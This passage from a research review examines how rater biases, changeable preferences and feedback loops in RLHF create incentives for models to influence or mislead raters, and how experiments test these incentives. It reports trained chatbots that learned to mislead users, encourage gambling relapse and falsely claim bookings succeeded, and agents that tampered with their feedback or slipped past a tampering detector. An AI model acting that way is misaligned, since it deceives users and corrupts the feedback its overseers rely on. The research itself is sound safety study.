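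However, the researchers generated the biased labels rather than collecting them from people, so the experiment shows that the correction can work if raters are biased in this way, but not that they are. The correction also depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy was over 80 points higher than with ordinary training. For the four where the judge was close to guessing, the gain was no more than one point. Persuasive wrong answers may be harder to correct for than textbook fallacies, because the same text could also persuade the judge.

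### Preference or bias?

Horter and colleagues could label a choice as biased because their puzzles had right answers. Ratings alone don't say which part of a choice is bias. Suppose people prefer the warmer of two replies 60% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.41. All we learn is a sum:

> value of warmth to the rater + bias towards warmth = 0.41

Warmth might be worth 0.41 to raters, with no bias. It might also be worth nothing, with a bias of 0.41, or even −1, with a bias of 1.41 that leads raters to choose warmth they would rather not have. All three accounts predict the same ratings, but they imply different choices of chatbot.

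*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives this problem a general form. It describes a person by a reward function (what the person wants) and a "planner", which turns those wants into behaviour and contains every bias and mistake. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. For example, someone who always picks the truthful answer may want the truth and choose well, want falsehood and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing and pick truthful answers out of habit.

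The last two accounts seem contrived, but we can't dismiss them as too complicated. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes only a few extra symbols in a computer program, so the reversed account is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some absurd accounts are even simpler than the sensible one, because a realistic description of human biases is long. Their argument is partly informal and assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. It also assumes the observer already knows exactly how the person behaves, so more data wouldn't help.

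An assumption about what people want, taken from outside the ratings, does help to separate influence from preference. Most of us would agree that good prose doesn't make a wrong answer to a factual question better. That assumption lets us read a rise in false positive rates as influence. We have no equivalent assumption for advice and comfort, where a user who prefers the warmer reply may be easily flattered or may just want warmth.

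Another possible anchor is the person's own later judgement, once they know how things turned out. The simulated shoppers who learned what they had really bought gave better feedback than those who rated the chatbot immediately. Later judgement works as an anchor only if the model hasn't changed the person in the meantime.

### Raters who change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a rater by a "cognitive state" that includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI system's actions can change this state, and each state has its own reward function. Developers then have to decide whether to count the ratings of the rater as they were at the start, as they are now, or as they will be.

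In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he hates this, and the first exposure scores −100. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure +100. If the system's reward at each step comes from Bob as he is at that moment, and leaving him alone scores zero, then exposing him in all of H exchanges earns

> −100 + 100 × (H − 1) = 100 × (H − 2)

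so converting Bob pays whenever there are more than two exchanges. Live feedback from users resembles this case.

A system that uses only Bob's original preferences has no incentive to convert him, and a reward model fitted in advance comes close to being such a system. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when he gave his ratings, the system will keep supplying conspiracy theories and may keep him from changing his mind, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". They compare eight ways of deciding whose preferences to satisfy, and each either permits some influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable choice. They also point out that the same numbers can fit a different story in which the influence is welcome, so the identification problem arises here too.

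Several measurements show that people's states change. When Jones and colleagues had students discuss a question they were unsure about, the students' average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, although their accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. A confident rater would presumably judge the same explanation differently from an unsure one.

Raters' beliefs about the system being trained also matter. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, participants watched a simulated car drive well or crash, then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. People who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed reliably from a third that saw no introductory video. The analysis included only answers that people gave with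 extreme confidence.

These raters' apparent bias may have been sound judgement based on a belief that nobody recorded. For example, a shortcut along a cliff edge is a good route for a perfect driver but not for a clumsy one, so a sensible rater takes the driver's skill into account. In a simulated version, a clumsy agent did better when its raters knew how clumsy it was than when they assumed it was perfect.

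Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider states that come from the work itself, such as strain from reading distressing material. If a share f of ratings comes from people in an altered state, and that state raises the probability of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall probability moves by

> f × δ

If f is 20% and δ is 15 points, a 50–50 choice becomes 53–47, a score difference of about 0.12. At an optimisation strength of 5, that would multiply the odds of the favoured answer by 1.8. The effects would largely cancel if strain pushed some raters one way and others the opposite way, but working the same schedule or seeing the same kinds of upsetting prompts could push them all in the same direction.

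Shared conditions also make a shift harder to measure. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, if judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the pool provides about as much information as 48 independent raters. The evidence for strain comes mostly from content moderators, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose testing whether a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content, but the test would require companies' internal records.

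Distinguishing a change in the rater's state from a fixed bias requires ratings from before and after a conversation with the model. One could have people rate a set of answers, talk to the model, and then rate a matching set that the model didn't write. The ratings would shift if the conversation changed the raters' beliefs or mood, but not if the raters have a fixed taste for flattery. The studies of persuasion and agreement come close to this design, but they mostly measure beliefs twice and ratings once.

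### Judgements made on the spot

All these models assume that a rater has some preference before being asked. Wu tested how firmly people hold preferences they have just expressed. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice on the next page. Four times per participant, that page instead showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. Psychologists call this failure choice blindness.

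Some explanations followed the swapped text closely. One participant had picked an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which says that Lucifer is itself a planet, as specific and accurate. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice without noticing that the text had changed. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, many of them only in a questionnaire afterwards.

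The result is easy to overstate because the swap came after the choice, when an ordinary pipeline would already have recorded the label. Participants also saw one response with nothing to compare it to, which makes the task partly a test of memory. The experiment does undermine the use of raters' explanations as evidence of why they chose, including the written reasons in Wen and colleagues' study, although those raters were judging one answer and had a passage to check it against.

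Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that how a question is asked can also change the choice. They taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game, so that everyone had the same goal, and asked them to compare short stretches of driving. People can compare the stretches by the total points each earned or by how far each fell short of the best possible driving. These two methods can give different results, because a driver may collect a few coins while missing a chance to reach the destination.

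Displaying either statistic moved people's choices towards it, although nobody told them to use it. Training people in one method had the same effect within the same game. In a new game, people trained to add up points kept doing so, but those trained in the harder method didn't keep using it, perhaps because learning it had tired them out. Changing only the wording of the question reliably affected choices in some versions of the experiment.

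Developers therefore partly choose the rater model. If they want raters to reward accuracy, they can train them to look for it and ask them about it. The evidence is indirect for chatbots, because these ways of comparing are mostly equivalent when people judge a single reply, and the delivery game involved no attempts at persuasion.

### A susceptible few

In the simulation where a chatbot learned to mislead only 2% of its users, the simulated users were a mixture of types. There is little evidence that real people fall into such types. Personality did little to explain who gave in to a bad adviser, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. In the reading and programming experiments, error rates rose for most raters, not just a few.

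In Wu's experiment, 39 of the 50 participants missed all four swaps. If everyone had the same 91% chance of missing each swap, we would expect about 34 to miss all four. The difference could mean that some people are more watchful than others, but chance could easily produce a difference this size.

None of these studies could have ruled out a rare type of rater. If 2% of people are gameable, a random group of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. The chance is 49% for 35 people, the number of readers in Wen and colleagues' study, and 82% for their 10 programmers. Averages from such groups describe almost only the majority.

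A direct search would be fairly easy if the types were as distinct as the simulations assume. Suppose researchers show five harmful replies to each of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are gameable. Gameable people approve such replies 90% of the time and everyone else 10% of the time. If the researchers selected everyone who approved at least four, they would find about 18 of the 20 gameable people and, on average, fewer than one of the others. A second session would show whether the same people approved most of the replies again. If susceptibility varied gradually, or depended more on the subject than the person, no separate group would appear, and a model of the average rater with some spread would be enough.

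### When the simple model is enough

Ghafouri and colleagues say it is reasonable to treat ratings as noisy measurements of quality when raters agree on what they are judging, have stable views about it, and are asked a question that captures those views. Choosing between a working program and one that crashes probably meets all three conditions, but judging whether a reply to a grieving person is supportive enough may meet none of them.

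The effect of a bias also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. Suppose the worse answer benefits from a bias of 0.41. If raters would otherwise choose the better answer 90% of the time, they will still choose it 86% of the time, so the bias hardly matters. If they would otherwise choose it only 55% of the time, they will choose it 45% of the time, and the reward will favor the worse answer.

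A simple model of the raters can therefore describe them well at the start of training and badly at the end. The first pairs of answers may differ mostly in quality. Training then favours whatever earns approval, and once the obvious faults are gone, the answers may be so close in quality that the raters' biases determine which one they prefer. Developers could test whether the rater model still holds by collecting new ratings of the trained model's answers and checking them against the truth where possible.

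| Rater model | Supporting evidence | Evidence against it as a full account | Measurement that would separate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy but faithful | People seldom reverse clear differences in harm | Persuasive wording raises approval of the same wrong answer | Repeat ratings, with quality and style varied separately |
| Limited information | Corrections and access to evidence reduce errors | People follow advisers they later rate as error-prone | The same answers with more time or verified evidence |
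| Systematic bias | People rate replies that take their side higher | Preference for agreement varies with the rater's role and the topic | Equally good answers that differ in one feature, with the evidence in view |
| Changeable state | Conversation raises confidence without accuracy | Few studies record ratings before and after | Ratings of unrelated answers before and after a conversation |
| Mixture of types | Weak links between traits and persuasion | Most raters in small studies err in similar ways | Repeated ratings from a thousand or more people |

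## How well do these experiments test incentive predictions?

A rater model alone can't predict that training will teach a model to influence raters. The raters' reactions also have to feed back into the reward, which happened in some of the main experiments but not in others.

### Where the rater sits in each experiment

During training, the experiment by Wen and colleagues had this graph:

> answer → score from an automatic stand-in → reward

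The stand-in stayed the same throughout, whatever the language model wrote. Real raters came in only after training had ended:

> answer → rater's belief → verdict

No arrow leads from that verdict to the reward, so by the path criterion there was no incentive to influence these raters' beliefs. Everitt and colleagues point out that their definition ignores side effects. Even if every optimal policy changes a variable in the same way, there is no instrumental control incentive on it unless the variable affects the reward. Misleading the raters was a side effect in this sense.

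The result shows that text which exploits a fixed model of human raters can also sway people. This still matters for ordinary RLHF, because when developers collect ratings first and optimise afterwards, their setup has the same graph.

Williams and colleagues put simulated users inside the training loop, and the graph depended on the setting. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the model gave a single reply and the user rated it:

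> reply + the user's existing wishes or opinions → rating

The user's wish to gamble, or their politics, was there before the model replied, and the reply couldn't change it. The other two settings had a longer chain. In booking-assistance it was

> reply → user's belief about the booking → rating

and in action-advice

> reply → what the user does → how it turns out → later ratings

In action-advice, a second language model estimated how likely the user was to go through with the harmful action. The program used that estimate to draw the user's decision at random and added the decision to the conversation, so it recorded the decision that the chatbot was influencing. In booking-assistance, the "belief" is an interpretation, because a language model only read what the user could see and produced a rating.

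### Pleasing a user and changing one

The formal test for an incentive treats these settings differently. Suppose a customer rates "Your flight is booked" 9 out of 10 if they believe it and 2 if they know the tool failed. If the reply stays false but the customer has the belief an honest reply would have produced, the rating falls from 9 to 2, so there is an incentive to influence the customer's belief.

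Suppose a user in therapy-talk wants to gamble and likes being encouraged. If we keep the encouraging reply but give the user the wish they would have had after a cautious one, the rating doesn't change, because the wish is the same. The model earns its reward by finding the reply that this type of user already likes. That exploits a disposition without influencing the user's wishes.

The encouraging reply could also make the user feel good, and if that feeling is added to the graph, the path runs through the user. Almost any rating involves some such reaction, so the incentive has to be stated for a particular variable. The usual worry about RLHF is that training leads models to change users' beliefs, wishes and actions, and therapy-talk gives little evidence about that. It does show that a model can learn to encourage a relapse, which is harmful whether or not the graph includes the user's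 feelings.

In an appendix, Williams and colleagues define these terms differently. They call all of their results "feedback gaming" and reserve "feedback tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in a user's values. By that definition, even the false booking is gaming, since the customer still wants the same thing as before.

Experiments that train on single replies cannot test for slower kinds of influence. A chatbot might make someone more dependent on it and so easier to please the next week, but this training does not reward that, and each round used new users. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became so unstable that harm was not much greater than with one or two steps. They blame their training method for this.

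### What a negative result can mean

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, provide useful terms for results like that one. An incentive is "present" if the behaviour would improve performance. It is "revealed" if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance. It is "pursued" if the learner actually does so. Present incentives are not always revealed, and learners do not always pursue the revealed ones.

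One of their tests shows how this can happen. A program guesses two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them removes all the variation in the other next time. That guess adds about 0.25 to the squared error now, but later error falls by the other number's whole variance. Learners given ordinary training did not exploit this. When the researchers added population-based training, which regularly replaces the weakest of several learners with copies of the strongest, the learners could start to exploit it, even though the measure of error was the same. In a simulated news recommender, adding population-based training produced earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests.

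Something similar could happen with chatbots. A developer might train on ratings of single replies but release the version whose users are most satisfied after a month. That choice could favour a version that changes its users, even though the training itself could not.

There are several ordinary reasons why a model might fail to pursue an incentive that is present:

- **Weak exploration.** Training can't reinforce a lie that the model never tells. Williams and colleagues sampled 160 conversations per environment in each round. If a model lies once in 1,000 replies, 20 such rounds will include a lie 96% of the time. If it lies once in 100,000, the figure is 3%. A model can also reach the lie in small steps that each earn slightly more, which may be how theirs did.
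- **Short training.** In the follow-up to their work, one model became exploitative only in the second half of its run.
- **A penalty on change.** Suppose raters prefer some behaviour 60% of the time and the model starts out showing it once in 1,000 answers. At an optimisation strength of 5, it would rise to about 0.75% of answers, and a sample of 250 would miss it completely 15% of the time.
- **Easy gains from being right.** When critics reran the reading experiment with the full stories, accuracy rose by 23 points. A model that can gain so much approval honestly may learn little about persuasion until those gains run out.

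A negative result is more informative if researchers know the model was capable of the behavior they were looking for. For agents, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) infers a model's capabilities from subtasks, then measures how fully the model uses them on the whole task. In experiments with raters, researchers could instruct the starting model to defend wrong answers. If it convinces people when told to but not after feedback training, a lack of ability doesn't explain the negative result.

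A positive result shows that a particular learner can find the behaviour under a particular rater model. If researchers built the vulnerability into a simulated user, the result gives no evidence of how common that vulnerability is among real users.

### Does it matter how the model got there?

Even a clear positive result is open to explanations in which the model has no aim of influencing anyone. It may lack the information to be right, as with the shortened stories in the reading experiment, so that only its arguments can improve. It may be hallucinating, in which case training could just preserve the inventions that raters find plausible. The models that Wen and colleagues trained invented evidence beforehand too. (Prosecutor models trained to persuade a simulated juror seemed to be both deceiving and hallucinating.)

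Training may also make rewarded phrases more common without the model representing the rater at all. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues encouraged some users and not others based on their favourite colour, and it could do this just by associating a cue with a type of reply.

The standard defence is that an incentive claim is about what the reward favours, however the model reasons. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats an agent as intentionally influencing something if it has an incentive to influence it and does so. This definition applies to any algorithm. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that exploiting an incentive may require advanced causal reasoning, but quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that competence often comes before comprehension.

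This defence seems right, but it changes what counts as a test. If the claim is only about what the reward favours, measuring how easily the raters are influenced is enough to test it, and there is no need to train a model. A training run tests the additional claim that a given learner will find what the reward favours.

How a model chooses its replies affects what it does when circumstances change. A chatbot that has learned a stock phrase will probably keep claiming that bookings succeeded even after customers can see the tool's output, while one that chooses replies for their effect on the customer should stop. Researchers could test this without further training, just by adding a line to the instructions saying what the customer can see. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines controlled changes to an agent's environment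 with probes of its internal representations. Researchers could use the same combination on models trained with feedback.

### Agents that could move their own scoreboard

The most direct way to test an incentive prediction is to train agents with and without the causal path that is predicted to create the incentive, then compare the results. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) did this in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, using agents that collect apples in a simulated 3D world. Each agent received its feedback as the distance between two blocks, which it could push.

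In one version, the agent performed an action and received an approval score for it. In the "decoupled" version, it drew two actions independently from the same policy, performed one, and received approval for the other. If a is the action it performs and k the action being judged, then

> feedback = approval of k + distortion caused by a

When a and k are the same action, the distortion raises the feedback for pushing a block. When they are independent, it raises the average feedback on every possible k by the same amount, so it does not favor pushing.

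| | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action performed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately drawn action | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on feedback the agent could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The two middle rows differ only in the path, and their results differ in the predicted direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning is a less clean comparison because it also counted long-term rewards. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The last row shows how often an agent disturbs the blocks when it has nothing to gain. Without that baseline, 6% might have looked like a small remaining incentive.

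Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising an ordinary agent whenever a detector noticed tampering. The agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. The penalty worked less well than removing the path through which the agent could gain from tampering.

The proof assumes that a distortion adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. A good mood that raises all of a rater's scores equally fits this assumption, but a persuasive argument raises only the score of the answer it supports, so decoupling would not remove the incentive to write persuasive arguments.

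### The closest test with a language model

The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues comes nearer to a two-arm test than the other language-model experiments described so far. Both arms used the same starting model and the same simulated customer. In one, the customer gave feedback straight after the conversation:

> advice → customer's belief → expected outcome → rating

In the other, the customer first learned how the purchase had turned out:

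> advice → customer's belief → purchase → actual outcome → rating

The second graph still has a path through the customer's belief, because useful advice works by changing what people believe. But it removes most of the reward for beliefs that are merely pleasant. The chatbot can convince a customer to expect an 8K television, but that doesn't change the resolution of the television that arrives.

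The researchers then gave the two chatbots to 200 people, half of them to each:

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the one that served customers better.

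The experiment used only ten shopping scenarios, with replies generated in advance, so it sampled far less of the chatbots' behaviour than one might expect from a study with 200 participants. Learning the outcome both reduced the reward for misleading the customer and gave a more accurate signal of which advice was good, so the improvement could have come from either effect.

### A stronger two-arm experiment

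Farquhar and colleagues propose a method that could separate those two effects. They call part of a situation, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. They train an agent only on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part, by calculating the reward as if that part were as it would have been after some default action.

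For a rater judging an answer, the default could be a bare statement of the same answer:

> reward = approval the answer would get if the rater believed what a bare statement of it would lead them to believe

A rater who has read the full explanation can't report how they would have rated the bare statement without it. But researchers can randomly assign some raters to judge the bare statement and others to judge the explained version, so that the two groups are, on average, equally persuadable.

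The experiment would use questions for which the model has all the relevant information. Researchers would first train it on correctness until accuracy stopped rising, so that persuasion was the main way left to gain approval. They would also check that persuasive wording raises these raters' approval of wrong answers, since otherwise there is no incentive to test. Two copies of the model would then continue training with the same pool of raters:

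- In the open arm, raters see the answer with the model's explanation and judge whether it is correct.
- In the cut arm, raters see only the answer, in fixed wording, and make the same judgement.

Both arms reward choosing the right answer, but only the open arm rewards a convincing explanation. Explanations in the cut arm might therefore get worse, as seems to have happened when Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness. To prevent this, a separate group who already know the right answer could score the explanations in both arms for clarity. Researchers would have to collect new ratings throughout training, because if they fitted a reward model once at the start, the raters would again have no part in the rest of training.

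Finally, new raters would judge explanations from both arms on questions where the two models had given the same wrong answer.

| Approval of wrong answers | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Rises more in the open arm | The model pursued the incentive to influence belief |
| Rises equally in both arms | More convincing writing is a by-product of training |
| Rises in neither, though the model can persuade when instructed | The incentive was present, but this training did not lead the model to pursue it |

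The case in the middle row is a real possibility. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent with no incentive to change something may still change it systematically as a side effect, so cutting the path is safe only where accidental influence is unlikely to do harm.

The experiment would have to be larger than the existing ones. Each arm would need about 390 independent verdicts on wrong answers to give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The original reading experiment based each false positive rate on roughly a quarter as many. Each arm would also need several training runs, because the ordinary agents' tampering rate in the block-pushing experiment varied by 20% across three runs of the same method.

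In a third arm, raters could see the explanation for a random half of the answers. If the incentive drives the change, the increase in approval of wrong answers in this arm should be between the increases in the other two.
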